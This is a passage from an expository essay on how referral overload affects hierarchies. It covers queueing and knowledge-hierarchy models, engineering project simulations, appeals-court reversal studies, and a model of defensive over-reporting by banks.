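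Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and Guimerà (2001), in *Communication in networks with hierarchical branching*, simulated these possibilities in trees whose members passed messages to each other. If members delivered more as their piles grew, the tree's backlog always stabilized. If they delivered at a constant rate, the backlog grew forever above a critical load, but some messages still got through. If they delivered less as their piles grew, a heavy enough load eventually stopped delivery completely.

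When the rate was constant, the member at the top was the most congested. In large trees, the total traffic the tree could carry depended on the number of branches that met at the top, not the number of levels. These messages went between random pairs of members, whereas referrals only go up, so the result is at most an analogy for the factory manager, who also sits where the branches meet.

### Garicano's model of who should know what

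The queue model treats the number of fitters and their rate of referral as fixed, but a firm can choose both. It can hire another manager or train its fitters to solve more problems themselves. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this choice in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000).

Each production worker meets one problem per period. Garicano orders the problems from most to least common and writes F(Z) for the share of all problems that fall within the first Z of the list. Learning costs *c* per unit of Z for everyone. A worker who cannot solve a problem does not know who can, so they ask someone in the layer above. That person spends time *h* on the problem whether or not they know the answer. If they don't, they pass it up to the next layer, where someone else also spends *h* on it.

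In the best arrangement, production workers learn to solve the most common problems and each higher layer learns to solve rarer ones. Suppose the fitters can solve a problem that makes up 1% of cases, while their manager can solve one that makes up 10%. If they swapped this knowledge, training would cost the same, but the share of problems the fitters refer would fall by nine percentage points. The firm can keep making such swaps until the fitters can solve all the most common problems worth teaching them.

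The number of managers follows from this. If the layers below can together solve the first Z problems, a share 1 − F(Z) of problems reaches the next layer, and each takes up *h* of somebody's time. That layer therefore needs

managers = h[1 − F(Z)] × production workers

The span of control is the number of subordinates per superior. For the layer directly above the production workers, it is

span = production workers ÷ managers = 1 / (h[1 − F(Z)])

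If *h* is 0.1 and workers leave 20% of problems unsolved, the span is 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers per manager. If they leave 40% unsolved, referrals per worker double and the span halves to 25.

Higher layers work in the same way. Suppose 1,000 fitters can solve 80% of problems, the first layer of managers can bring this to 95%, and the next layer to 99%. With *h* at 0.1, the firm needs 20 managers in the first layer, 5 in the second and 1 at the top. Each first-layer manager supervises 50 fitters, but the managers above them supervise only four or five people each. This is because a fitter asks for help with one problem in five, whereas a manager deals with referrals all day and sends on a fifth or a quarter of them. The first-layer managers spend a quarter of their time on problems they can't solve.

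Chen and Suen (2016), in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, report an average span of 8.3 technicians and skilled workers per manager or owner in Colombian manufacturing plants. With *h* at 0.1, Garicano's formula cannot give a span below ten, which is the span when workers refer every problem they meet. Referrals in these plants may take longer than an *h* of 0.1 implies, or workers may meet more problems. Managers also do many things besides answering questions, so a small span doesn't show that they have time to spare.

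### Cheaper training and cheaper communication

A fall in either *c* or *h* saves the firm money, but workers refer fewer problems when *c* falls and more when *h* falls. Cheaper knowledge makes it worth teaching workers to solve rarer problems themselves. When communication is cheaper, the firm teaches them less because it is worth letting them ask about more common problems.

For example, suppose a fitter meets 250 problems a year and a manager's time costs $400 a day. Each referral takes a tenth of the manager's day, so it costs $40. Teaching a fitter to handle one type of problem costs $200 a year. A type that makes up a share *f* of all problems comes up 250 × *f* times a year and would cost $10,000 × *f* in referrals, so it is worth teaching if *f* is more than 2%. Suppose also that the most common type makes up half of all problems, and each type after that is half as common as the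 one before. The firm should then teach its fitters the first five types, and they will refer the remaining 3.1% of problems.

If the cost of training halves, the threshold falls to 1%. The fitters learn a sixth type and refer half as many problems as before. If instead the time per referral halves, the threshold rises to 4%. The fitters learn only four types and refer twice as many problems, so the manager is exactly as busy as before.

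The exact cancellation comes from the halving pattern and from holding the cost of a manager's time fixed. With a different pattern, managers might have somewhat more or less to do. But a firm that makes it quicker to ask for help should not count on its managers having more free time, because it now has a reason to let people ask more.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) applies the same reasoning to wages. Better communication lets an expert answer questions for more people, which raises the expert's pay. It also makes less skilled workers' knowledge less valuable, because they can now ask an expert. This fits American wages since the late 1980s, as the gap between the top and the middle widened and the gap between the middle and the bottom narrowed slightly. Other economists attribute the same pattern to computers and offshoring, which replaced routine middle-wage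 work, so the wage data are weak evidence for the model.

Other studies test the theory more directly. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a study of growing French firms, in which the wages in each layer changed very differently depending on whether the firm added a layer of management. In American law firms, more knowledgeable lawyers led larger teams, as the theory predicts. These results support the idea that firms use hierarchy to economize on knowledge, but they don't show how many questions went up the hierarchy or how long anybody waited for an answer.

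### Waiting at every layer

In Garicano's model, referrals never wait. The firm hires just enough managers to handle the average number of referrals, as if they arrived evenly through the day. But when referrals arrive at random, a queue with only that much capacity grows without limit. In the example with a span of 50, each fitter meets one problem a day and refers a fifth of them, so the manager receives ten referrals a day on average and can decide ten.

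Garicano's span is therefore better read as an upper limit. If the factory wants fitters to get an answer within a day on average, it can give the manager only 45 of them. If it wants answers in a fifth of a day, the limit is 25.

In *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001), the economist Beggs worked out the best hierarchy for a firm that has to trade lower costs against longer delays. Unskilled workers are cheap and can handle most tasks, but a task that needs more skill may have to pass through several layers before it reaches the right person, which causes delay.

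Suppose the pump factory has a foreman, a manager and a director, each of whom can decide ten referrals a day. The foreman receives eight a day, the manager nine and the director nine and a half. By the formula for a single queue, a problem that the foreman can settle takes half a day. One that only the director can settle takes 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 days, of which people spend only 0.3 days working on it. If the foreman settles most problems, the average delay will be fairly short, even though the hardest problems take seven times as long as the easy ones.

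A firm can avoid some of this waiting by teaching its workers more. Chen and Suen (2016) adapted Garicano's model so that the firm loses more revenue the higher a problem has to go before someone solves it. When delay becomes more costly, the firm in their model has fewer layers and larger spans, and people at every level learn more. The lowest-level workers' knowledge increases most, because a problem solved at the bottom avoids the delay at every layer above. *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies* (Chen and Suen, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about lower-level employees with a more general method. But the loss from delay at each layer in the 2016 model is fixed in advance, so a problem takes no longer to get through a busy layer than an idle one.

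Chen and Suen also looked for these effects in the Colombian plants, using about 55,000 yearly observations from 1981 to 1991. They treated exporters as firms for which delay is harmful, since shipping abroad is slow and foreign demand can change while goods are in transit. Other things being equal, exporting plants paid higher wages at every level and had on average 0.023 fewer layers, equivalent to one exporter in 43 having one layer fewer. Exporters also had slightly larger spans, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and Suen acknowledge that the results don't establish causation, and exporting is a rough measure of urgency.

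Giving busy departments more capacity also reduces waiting. Lederer models each department in a hierarchy as a queue in *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations* and asks how much capacity each one should have. Combining departments saves capacity, because one is often idle while another has a backlog. For example, two managers who each receive nine referrals a day take an average of one day to answer. If they share one queue of eighteen a day, the average falls to 0.53 days. This works only if either manager can decide any of the referrals.

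In Lederer's model, the difficulty of switching between different kinds of work limits such savings. A department with more subordinates processes information more slowly. In his illustration, doubling the number of subordinates cuts the department's effective speed to about 35% of what it was.

Lederer finds that in the best hierarchy, senior departments are less busy than junior ones. Because there are few departments at the top, adding capacity there shortens the delay more than spreading the same amount across the many departments below. This result depends on capacity costing the same at every level, and Lederer notes that the pattern reverses if senior people are expensive enough. Most firms pay senior managers much more, so the result doesn't show that they should be less busy, though it does count against judging a director's value by how busy the director is.

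Models of this kind also give different results for spans. In Lederer's best hierarchy, departments nearer the top have more subordinates. Patacconi's *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies* (2005) models a firm that weighs wages against delay and whose people risk duplicating each other's work, and it gives conditions under which the span shrinks toward the top. There seems to be no general rule about which level should have the largest span.

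### When uncertainty rises suddenly

Galbraith was concerned with organizations facing increasing uncertainty, which Garicano's model only partly covers. The model gives the best firm for each level of difficulty, but not how to get from one to another. Suppose a new pump raises the share of problems that fitters can't solve from 20% to 40%. If the fitters' training stays the same, the best span falls from 50 to 25, so a group of 50 fitters needs a second manager.

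Hiring a second manager takes, say, twenty working days. In the meantime, twenty referrals a day reach a manager who can decide ten, and the backlog grows to 200. When the second manager arrives, the two can decide twenty a day, which only keeps up with new referrals. The factory now has the right number of managers by Garicano's formula, but on average the backlog will never clear. The factory would need a third manager for another twenty days to clear it.

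Garicano's model also assumes that the firm knows how common each problem is, even one that is new to the fitter, and that somebody could have learned the answer beforehand. A problem that nobody has seen would take up *h* of someone's time in every layer and still be unsolved at the top. Some of Galbraith's exceptions are hard because the facts are in different departments, and training the fitter would not change that.

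Beggs's hierarchy would probably cope better with a small increase, because a firm that takes delay into account has a reason to keep some spare capacity. But it is still the best hierarchy for particular conditions, and if they change, the firm may need different layers, and reorganizing takes time. Chen and Suen were surprised to find that the number of layers changed from one year to the next in about 10% of their observations. However, they counted a layer as present if the plant employed anyone of that type, so a plant could gain a layer by hiring its first technician.

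The simple queue gives a clearer picture of a temporary surge. Suppose a manager can handle ten referrals a day, and twelve a day arrive for two working weeks before the rate returns to normal. The surge leaves a backlog of about twenty referrals. If the normal rate is five a day, the manager can clear the backlog in about four working days. If the normal rate is nine, clearing it takes about twenty working days, and another surge may well arrive before then.

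A lasting increase can be harder to notice. The averages in the table apply only once the queue has settled, which takes a long time near saturation. If a manager starts with an empty desk and begins to receive nine and a half referrals a day, the average delay will take several months to get close to two days. During the first few weeks, most fitters will get their answers fairly quickly, and the factory may conclude that it doesn't need another manager.

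In all of these calculations, fitters wait until they get an answer, and a manager with 200 open referrals examines each one as carefully as a manager with two.

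## What overloaded superiors do

A fitter with eight pumps to finish this week may give up and drill the plate, and a manager with 200 open referrals may decide most of them at a glance. Either reaction would shrink the backlog but could do damage that the length of the queue would not show.

Galbraith's argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. Researchers have tested many times whether uncertainty makes people communicate more. There is less evidence that the channel to the superior then fails, and most of it comes from a computer simulation, a few engineering projects and the American courts of appeals.

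### Uncertainty and communication

Daft and Lengel list five studies, published between 1978 and 1981, which found that work units with more varied tasks processed more information. Task variety is a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty. They also report that *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) found more communication in departments whose members depended more on each other. Five other studies on their list, the oldest from 1950, link task uncertainty to the amount or kind of information that people process.

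The claim about communication has a good deal of support. But as Daft and Lengel summarize them, the supporting findings are mostly about how much people communicate within a unit, while Galbraith's overload depends on how much they refer to their superior. Communication within a unit could increase while referrals fall. For example, two fitters who compare notes over a base plate add to the unit's communication and may save the manager a referral.

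Research in hospitals gives another reason not to treat communication as a symptom of overload. On Galbraith's account, rules save people from having to talk, so they start talking when no rule covers the situation. In *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups*, Gittell (2002) tested this idea on patient care and found that routines improved performance by increasing interaction among staff. For example, a discharge checklist might require a nurse to phone the physiotherapist when nobody would otherwise have called.

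In *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations*, Faraj and Xiao (2006) studied a medical trauma centre, where uncertainty is high, decisions have to be fast, and a mistake can be catastrophic. On Galbraith's theory, the senior doctors should be overloaded with referrals. Faraj and Xiao instead emphasize how the staff coordinate their expertise and talk problems through. If the people in the room can settle most surprises themselves, even extreme uncertainty need not create a backlog of referrals.

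### The manager's in-tray

In the late 1980s, a group at Stanford University began turning Galbraith's picture of an overloaded hierarchy into a computer program. Jin, Levitt and colleagues (1994), in *The "Virtual Design Team"*, describe how it simulates engineers at work on a large but fairly routine design, such as an oil refinery. An exception in the simulation goes through these steps:

1. An engineer finishes a piece of work and checks it. The program decides at random whether the work has failed, and failure is more likely if the work is complex or the engineer lacks the right skills.
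2. If the work has failed, the engineer refers the failure to a manager and waits. In a centralized project the referral tends to go to a senior manager, and in a decentralized one to the leader of the engineer's own subteam.
3. The referral stays in the manager's in-tray until the manager picks it out.
4. The manager tells the engineer to redo the work, correct it or ignore the failure.
5. If no decision arrives within a set time, the engineer ignores the failure and starts the next task.

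Jin and colleagues call the last step "delegation by default". How often it happens depends largely on how managers choose from their in-trays, which also hold design messages and some irrelevant mail. Simulated managers make half their picks by priority alone and a fifth by waiting time weighted by priority. For another fifth, they take whatever is on top, and they make the remaining tenth at random. These proportions are rough because Jin and colleagues based them on what they describe as limited field observations of design managers.

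Even so, a manager who works like this doesn't handle referrals in the orderly way the earlier calculations assumed. Suppose a routine question about a bolt hole lies in a tray with nineteen more urgent items, and new urgent items arrive as fast as the manager deals with the old ones. The manager will never reach the question by picking by priority or from the top of the pile. A random pick has a one in twenty chance of finding it, but only a tenth of picks are random, so the chance is 0.5% per pick. At ten picks a day, there is about a 60% chance that random picks alone would not reach it within two working weeks. The rule about waiting time should eventually lead the manager to pick it, but that rule also takes priority into account, so the question has to wait longer than an urgent item would.

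The average delay can therefore be misleading. A manager may answer every urgent referral the same day and let most of the routine ones lapse. That is sensible if the priorities are right, but before reading the referrals, a manager has limited information about which are important. A question that looks routine may be the first sign that the whole delivery of motors is wrong.

### Default delegation and its consequences

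In the 1994 simulation, an exception that nobody answers always leaves the fault in place. Real workers have more choices, and Levitt and Kunz (2002), in *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, describe default delegation as workers using their own best judgment about how to proceed. The workers may guess right, or the referral may have been unnecessary.

Because Jin and colleagues assume that engineers ignore any fault they get no answer about, their simulation cannot show that unanswered referrals lower quality. It can estimate how many referrals would go unanswered in a particular project, and which superiors they would be waiting on.

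Default delegation also stops the backlog from growing indefinitely. With twelve referrals a day and a manager who can decide ten, the backlog levels off if fitters give up waiting after a week, but about two referrals a day go unanswered. A manager who looked only at the size of the backlog might think that the overload had ended.

Levitt and Kunz argue that many of these problems come back. An unanswered technical question may leave a fault in a component, and two subteams that miss each other's messages may build parts that don't fit together. When somebody discovers the fault or the misfit, new questions go to managers who are already behind. Meanwhile, senior managers have what Levitt and Kunz call "a false sense of security", because they assume that somebody is answering the questions.

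A little algebra shows how much depends on the number of problems that return. Suppose each unanswered referral eventually causes *r* new ones on average. In the example, twelve referrals a day come from the work itself, two more than the manager can decide. If *u* referrals a day go unanswered, they add *r* × *u* new ones, so once things settle down

*u* = 2 + *r* × *u*, which gives *u* = 2 / (1 − *r*)

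In each case, the original excess is two referrals a day. If no unanswered referrals come back, two go unanswered each day. If half come back, the number rises to four. If four-fifths come back, it rises to ten, which is as many as the manager decides in a day. At *r* = 1, when all of them come back, the number keeps growing.

The value of *r* probably varies widely between kinds of work. It might be close to zero in a factory where fitters usually guess right. It could easily be above one on a rocket, where one badly placed cable can affect several other systems. The calculation also assumes that problems come back while the project is still running, but some will come back only when the customer switches on the pump.

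### Checking the simulation against real projects

Jin and colleagues compared their program with three industrial projects. They ran it three to five times for each situation, with different random numbers, and averaged the results. In one comparison, on the design of a subsea oil module, they asked what would happen if more decisions about exceptions went to senior managers. In theory this should slow the project down, because senior managers have a wider view and so order more rework, and because the subteams wait longer for their decisions.

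The simulated project took 4% longer when it was more centralized, whereas the real project's manager expected an increase of 17%. Jin and colleagues call this the right order of magnitude, but on a project of 200 working days it is the difference between 8 extra days and 34. The 17% was a forecast, since nobody carried out the project twice. The comparison shows that the program and an experienced manager agreed about the direction of the effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet calibrated the program's numbers.

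The Stanford group ran a more striking test in the mid-1990s, on an American defence contractor's project to adapt a navy missile to launch a commercial satellite. The navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, but commercial customers wanted delivery in one. Three months in, the group modelled the two largest of the project's five development teams. According to Levitt and Kunz, the program predicted no trouble for the structure team, but a severe backlog in an avionics subteam of three engineers who were supporting an outside supplier of cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that connect a rocket's electronics.

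The contractor had outsourced the harnesses to save money. The model predicted that, on the compressed schedule, supporting the new supplier would take about ten times as much coordination as supporting the old in-house group. The subteam's backlog would exceed 50 working days at times, its engineers would miss many messages from other people, and the launch would be about four months late. Enlarging the subteam to five engineers and choosing more skilled ones would have reduced both the delay and the risk of faults. The project's leaders, who regarded the exercise as experimental, made no changes.

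The rocket launched four months late, within a few days of the predicted date. It soon went out of control, and the safety officer had to destroy it and the satellite. The company concluded from the flight data that the most likely cause was a cable harness that ran too close to a heat source. The insulation had melted and the wires had short-circuited.

The forecast is remarkable because the model predicted both the length of the delay and the part that probably failed. But Levitt and Kunz are describing their own method, which companies had used on more than 100 projects by the time they wrote, and they naturally chose a case where it did well. They don't say whether the structures team avoided trouble. They also don't trace the misrouted cable to a particular unanswered question, and an engineer who isn't overloaded can make the same mistake.

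The overloaded engineers in this case were also not superiors in the usual sense. Their job was to coordinate with a supplier, which is closer to one of Galbraith's lateral relations than to his hierarchy. If the story is right, moving coordination out of the hierarchy can move the overload too, in this case to three engineers whose backlog senior managers are less likely to notice.

Levitt and Kunz's other main case involves an overloaded superior more directly. In 1998, a company developing a handheld organizer needed a custom chip by the third week of May. A conventional plan, which counted only direct work, suggested the team could nearly meet that date. The simulation added time for coordination, rework and supervision, and predicted that the chip would be ready in mid-September. The worst bottleneck in the simulation was the chip architect, who would fall up to eighteen working days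 behind while trying to do his own work, coordinate with colleagues, attend meetings and answer questions from two subteams.

Extra capacity for the architect saved only about three weeks, after which the teams that designed and verified the chip's logic became the worst bottlenecks. Adding three more staff, the most the team could absorb, brought the date forward to early August. Reassigning tasks and hiring outside specialists saved another month or so. Letting lower-level people make more of the decisions saved only a few days and pushed the predicted share of missed communications too high on some key tasks. The team finally met the target by lowering a standard, which in Galbraith's terms meant accepting some slack. It chose a slower chip that was still fast enough for the product.

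The team finished in the second week of May, slightly ahead of the revised prediction, which is some evidence that the revised plan was realistic. The team never tried the original plan, so the finish date can't confirm that it would have overrun until September or that the architect would have fallen behind.

### Appeals courts under a flood of cases

An engineering project happens only once, so it is hard to tell what a manager would have decided with more time. Courts of appeals are easier to study because they review thousands of broadly similar cases and record their decisions. They also have superiors and subordinates of a sort. In the American federal system, a party that loses in a district court can ask a regional court of appeals, known as a circuit, to reverse the judgment.

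Unlike a referral, an appeal is sent by the losing party, not by the district judge, who would usually prefer not to be reviewed. A circuit court must also rule on every appeal it receives, whereas the Supreme Court chooses its cases and a manager can ignore a fitter's note. Any effect of overload should therefore appear in how long the circuit court takes or in what it decides.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) uses a sudden increase in appeals to the federal circuit courts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US attorney general ordered the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department, to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The board switched to a faster procedure in 2002 and doubled its output almost immediately. People who lost there could appeal directly to a federal circuit court, and a growing share did. Most lived in areas covered by the Second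 Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which covers the western states. The number of cases reaching those two courts rose by more than 40%, while the number reaching the other circuits changed much less.

Huang looked at civil appeals from the district courts, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright, rather than at the immigration appeals. Comparing immigration appeals before and after 2002 would show little, because the new procedure probably changed their quality as well as their number. The surge of immigration appeals had not gone through the district courts, and almost the only link between the two kinds of case was that the same court of appeals had to handle both.

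Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil judgments at least in part, and the Ninth about 13%. Three years into the surge in immigration cases, both rates were about four percentage points lower than Huang estimated they would have been without it, based on the other circuits. That is a drop of roughly four in ten reversals in the Second Circuit and three in ten in the Ninth. The drop remained when Huang excluded cases involving people without lawyers, which get special treatment, and also when he excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers may have been busy with immigration.

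In an earlier crisis, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen seats were empty by the spring of 1998 because the Senate would not confirm new judges. Reversals in civil cases fell as the vacancies accumulated and recovered sharply once the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. So the court reversed less both when it had more cases and when it had fewer judges. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the new appointments both raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, but reversals fell with the departures and rose after the appointments.

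This is the best evidence that an overloaded superior decides differently. It also shows a kind of failure that the Virtual Design Team leaves out. Every appeal got an answer, but the overloaded judges more often left the lower court's decision alone. For the losing party, that can be hard to distinguish from default delegation. It may be even harder to detect, because an unanswered referral stays in the tray, while a hasty ruling looks just like a careful one.

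The overload also harmed people who had done nothing to cause it. Similarly, if purchasing sent the pump factory's manager too many questions, the manager would be more likely to tell assembly to carry on as before. Someone studying only assembly would find no change in the number or difficulty of its referrals and might conclude that the manager had become more trusting.

### Was the lighter scrutiny worse?

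Huang does not show that the extra affirmed judgments were wrong. His records cover whole courts and leave out what happened inside them. The judges may have read less carefully, but the courts may also have relied more on staff lawyers, heard fewer oral arguments, or put off the harder cases. Judge Ruggero Aldisert, whom Huang quotes, suggested that a judge who is short of time may be tempted to affirm because reversing a judgment takes a researched opinion.

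Deferring more under pressure can also be reasonable. Another judge, Calvert Magruder, thought that appeals judges were more likely to be right than trial judges mainly because "we have more time for reflection and study". If so, an appeals court that loses its extra time loses much of its advantage over the trial judge, and forcing it to reverse as often as before could add mistakes. Similarly, if the factory manager has only two minutes for a referral, he may do better to leave the decision to the fitter, who has at least seen the plate.

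This makes default delegation look more like a crude adjustment than a breakdown. As the superior's decisions get worse, there is more reason to leave decisions to subordinates. But nobody chooses which ones to leave, and overload shifts a whole class of cases to subordinates, including those where they lack the necessary facts.

### Adding judges

If overload reduces reversals, extra judges should increase them. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this in 24 state appeals courts, using more than 700,000 opinions from 1970 to 2024. Each additional judgeship was associated with a reversal rate 0.50 percentage points higher (standard error 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to +1.31, so the true effect could be zero. Howell's table of results gives a smaller estimate of 0.3 points (standard error 0.3), which is also inconclusive.

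Huang found that a rise in cases of about 40% lowered reversals in the federal courts by about four points. The state courts averaged about thirteen authorized judges, so adding one to a court of that size reduces the cases per judge by about 7%. If the effect is proportional, one more judge should raise reversals by about 0.7 points. Both that increase and zero are well inside Howell's interval, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

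Howell attributes this to the data. Only four of the courts ever added four or more judges at once, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a large expansion. The opinions come from CourtListener, an online database with nearly all the opinions that set precedents but an uneven selection of the others. Howell's program also classified outcomes differently from a human reader about 14% of the time. Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because new judges may be more willing to reverse than the old ones.

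Howell also repeated Huang's comparison for the Second Circuit. With the official court records that Huang had used, reversals fell and recovered just as he reported. With CourtListener's opinions, they stayed flat. Howell concludes that the database is too poor to detect even a well-established effect, which would explain the weak result for the state courts. Alternatively, the Second Circuit may have kept reversing at its usual rate in cases that set precedents and reversed fewer of the others, most of which are missing from CourtListener. An overloaded court would then be protecting its most important cases, much as the simulated managers do with their in-trays. Either way, repeating the comparison on Huang's own records confirms his calculation but doesn't provide independent evidence for his conclusion.

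Howell found one more hint in the federal courts. In 1979, the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel to hear bankruptcy appeals, which took some work away from its ordinary judges. The circuit's reversal rate then rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to the other circuits when Howell compared individual opinions. When he compared yearly averages, the rise was 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

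### Busy managers in an architecture firm

Judges review finished work. Most managers also give instructions beforehand, and overload can affect those too. Dessein, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Management of Knowledge Work*, using monthly records of the hours that architects at a Japanese firm spent on design jobs between 2004 and 2016. Each job had a manager, who dealt with the client, planned the work and assigned it to a team of up to about ten architects. Managers ran anywhere from a few jobs to more than 100.

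Managers put in most of their time at the start of a job, and their busiest period came before the team's. When a manager's workload increased, the manager spent less time on the early stages relative to the team. Dessein and colleagues report that the team then worked longer hours to make up for it. In an earlier abstract, however, they wrote that a busier manager strained the team's time on the project as well as the manager's own. The finding that busy managers cut back at the start seems more secure than any conclusion about how their teams responded.

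This suggests another way overload could lead to more overload. A manager who spends less time planning a job will probably leave more situations uncovered, which the team will later refer to the manager as exceptions. Deciding these leaves the manager even less time to plan the next job. This is a conjecture, because Dessein and colleagues did not count referrals. The cycle could start without any faults or unanswered questions.

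They also found that jobs took more of the team's hours and earned less when managers spent either more or less time on them than the model predicted. The managers may not have caused this, since a difficult client could easily have taken up everybody's time and reduced the profit. A difficult client is a harder explanation to apply when managers spent less time than predicted, though they might have neglected jobs that already looked unlikely to make money.

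The link from uncertainty to overload is still mostly a deduction. Huang's flood came from a change in government procedure, not from more uncertain work, and the architects' managers were busy because they had many jobs. To test the whole of Galbraith's argument, a researcher would need a log of referrals from a firm whose work was becoming less predictable, showing when workers sent each question up, when the answer came back, and what they did in the meantime. The researcher could then give a sample of the unanswered questions to a manager with plenty of time and check how often the workers had guessed right.

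## When more referrals carry less information

Suppose a manager receives 199 referrals and has time to read 50. If all 199 describe real faults, each is worth reading, and the factory needs another manager or fewer faults. If only 19 do, the manager will spend most of the day on false alarms, and so would a second manager. The backlog and delay are the same in both cases, but in the second the factory should find out why its fitters refer so much.

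Some needless referrals come from poor training, and some from rules that require people to report harmless things. Others are defensive. The subordinate doesn't need the superior's decision but wants protection from blame.

### Why a cautious subordinate reports almost everything

Suppose the factory reprimands any fitter who fails to report a base plate that turns out to be faulty, but not one who reports a sound plate. A fitter would give up 100 minutes to avoid the reprimand, and a referral takes her one minute to write. She should then report any plate with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. If 2% of plates are faulty and every fault is eventually discovered, that includes every plate she hasn't examined. If examining a plate takes five minutes, she has no reason to do it, because reporting it unexamined takes only one.

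The fitter does not count the manager's time when she decides whether to report a plate. If the manager spent 48 minutes on each referral and the fitter had to count those minutes as her own, she would report only plates with more than a 49% chance of being faulty.

### Strict and loose thresholds

In a hypothetical job with 1,000 subtasks, 20 are faulty. The superior can read at most 50 reports and recognizes the true ones. Under a strict threshold, subordinates report a fault only when they are fairly sure of it, and they send 36 reports, 16 of them true. The superior reads all 36 and finds 16 faults, but the other four go unreported.

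Under a loose threshold, subordinates send 199 reports, 19 of them true, so only one fault goes unreported. But the superior can read only 50 of them, about a quarter. If those 50 are picked at random, they contain 50 × 19/199, or about 5, true reports. Compared with the stricter threshold, subordinates send three more true reports, but the superior finds about eleven fewer faults.

A superior with more time would do better with the loose threshold. Someone who could read all 199 reports would find 19 faults, and the two thresholds lead to the same number of faults found at about 168 readings.

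If reports are ranked by confidence, the superior can do at least as well under the loose threshold as under the strict one. Suppose each subordinate states how sure they are, and the superior reads the most confident reports first. If everyone uses the same scale, the top 36 are exactly the reports that the strict threshold would have produced, and they contain 16 faults. The other 163 reports contain three more faults, and the superior can still read 14 of those reports. Choosing the 14 at random would add about a quarter of a fault on average, but with a good ranking the superior might find all three.

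This works only if the stated confidence is honest. A fitter who fears blame for silence will also fear blame for marking a real fault "probably nothing". Suppose subordinates move 64 of the 163 doubtful reports into the top category, and one of the 64 is true. The top category now holds 100 reports, 17 of them true, and a random 50 will contain eight or nine true reports on average. If subordinates mark everything as certain, the superior again finds about five.

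### Takáts's model of bank reports

Governments rely on banks to report customers who may be laundering money, which usually means disguising the proceeds of crime. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how the threat of fines affects these reports. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and concerns a single transfer that may or may not be laundering:

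1. The bank decides whether to pay to examine the transfer. If it does, it gets a high or a low signal, and laundering is more likely to give a high one.
2. A bank that has seen the signal decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
3. The government learns only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

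The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. It also cannot tell the government, which is the superior in this model, how strong each suspicion was, so the government receives the reports unranked.

A made-up example shows what the reports are worth. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then 90 laundering transfers and 90 innocent ones give a high signal, and only 10 of the 820 transfers with a low signal are laundering. Suppose also that the government's best policy is to match its chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer to the chance that the transfer is laundering. If the bank reports only high signals, the government's investigations have a 50% chance of success for reported transfers and about a 1.2% chance for the rest. It catches about 45 of the 100 laundering transfers.

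If the bank reports either nothing or everything, the government has to treat all transfers alike, so it gives each a 10% chance of success and catches 10 launderers. The average chance per transfer is also 10% when the bank reports selectively, but then the government can concentrate on the right transfers.

Now suppose it costs the bank $10 to examine a transfer and $100 to file a report. With a fine below about $3,100, the bank would rather risk the fine than examine anything. With a fine between about $25,500 and $672,400, it can do no better than to examine every transfer and report only the high signals. (Between $3,100 and $25,500, the model has no outcome in which both sides settle on one course of action.)

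When the fine exceeds $672,400, the bank also reports transactions with low signals. These transactions still have a 1 in 82 chance of involving laundering, and the government uncovers 1 in 82 of the unreported cases. Not reporting a low signal therefore leads to a fine once in 6,724 times. With a fine of $672,400, the expected fine is $100, which equals the cost of a report.

So higher fines first increase the number of launderers caught, from 10 to 45, then reduce it back to 10. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the claim that tax revenue falls when tax rates get too high. Excessive fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank pays for examinations and reports that give the government no useful information.

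The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm. A government that is more worried about laundering investigates unreported transfers harder, so a bank that doesn't report a transfer is more likely to get caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it. On this reasoning, the United States was wrong to raise fines under the Patriot Act, its main anti-terrorism law after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

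### Charging for reports

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. He also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that have reported well. His third proposal is to charge banks a fee for every report, because each report makes the others less informative and a bank has no reason to care about this unless it has to pay.

Fees matter most when reporting is cheap. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $1. The bank won't examine transfers and report selectively unless the fine is at least about $9,300, but it reports everything once the fine passes $6,724, so no fine produces useful reports. If the government adds a fee of $9 per report, any fine between about $10,800 and $67,240 will get the bank to examine transfers and report selectively. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, and each bank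 would still have a reason to hold back its weakest reports.

However, a fee applies to true reports as well as false ones, and if it is too high relative to the fine, the bank will stop looking for launderers. A factory that charged its fitters for referrals might similarly discourage a hesitant fitter from making a report that would have mattered. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, doubt that lower fines are realistic in the United States, whose legal system traditionally deters people with severe penalties.

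Both remedies would be less necessary if banks could honestly report how suspicious they were. In the model, labeling each report "low" or "high" would restore all the lost information.

### The American figures

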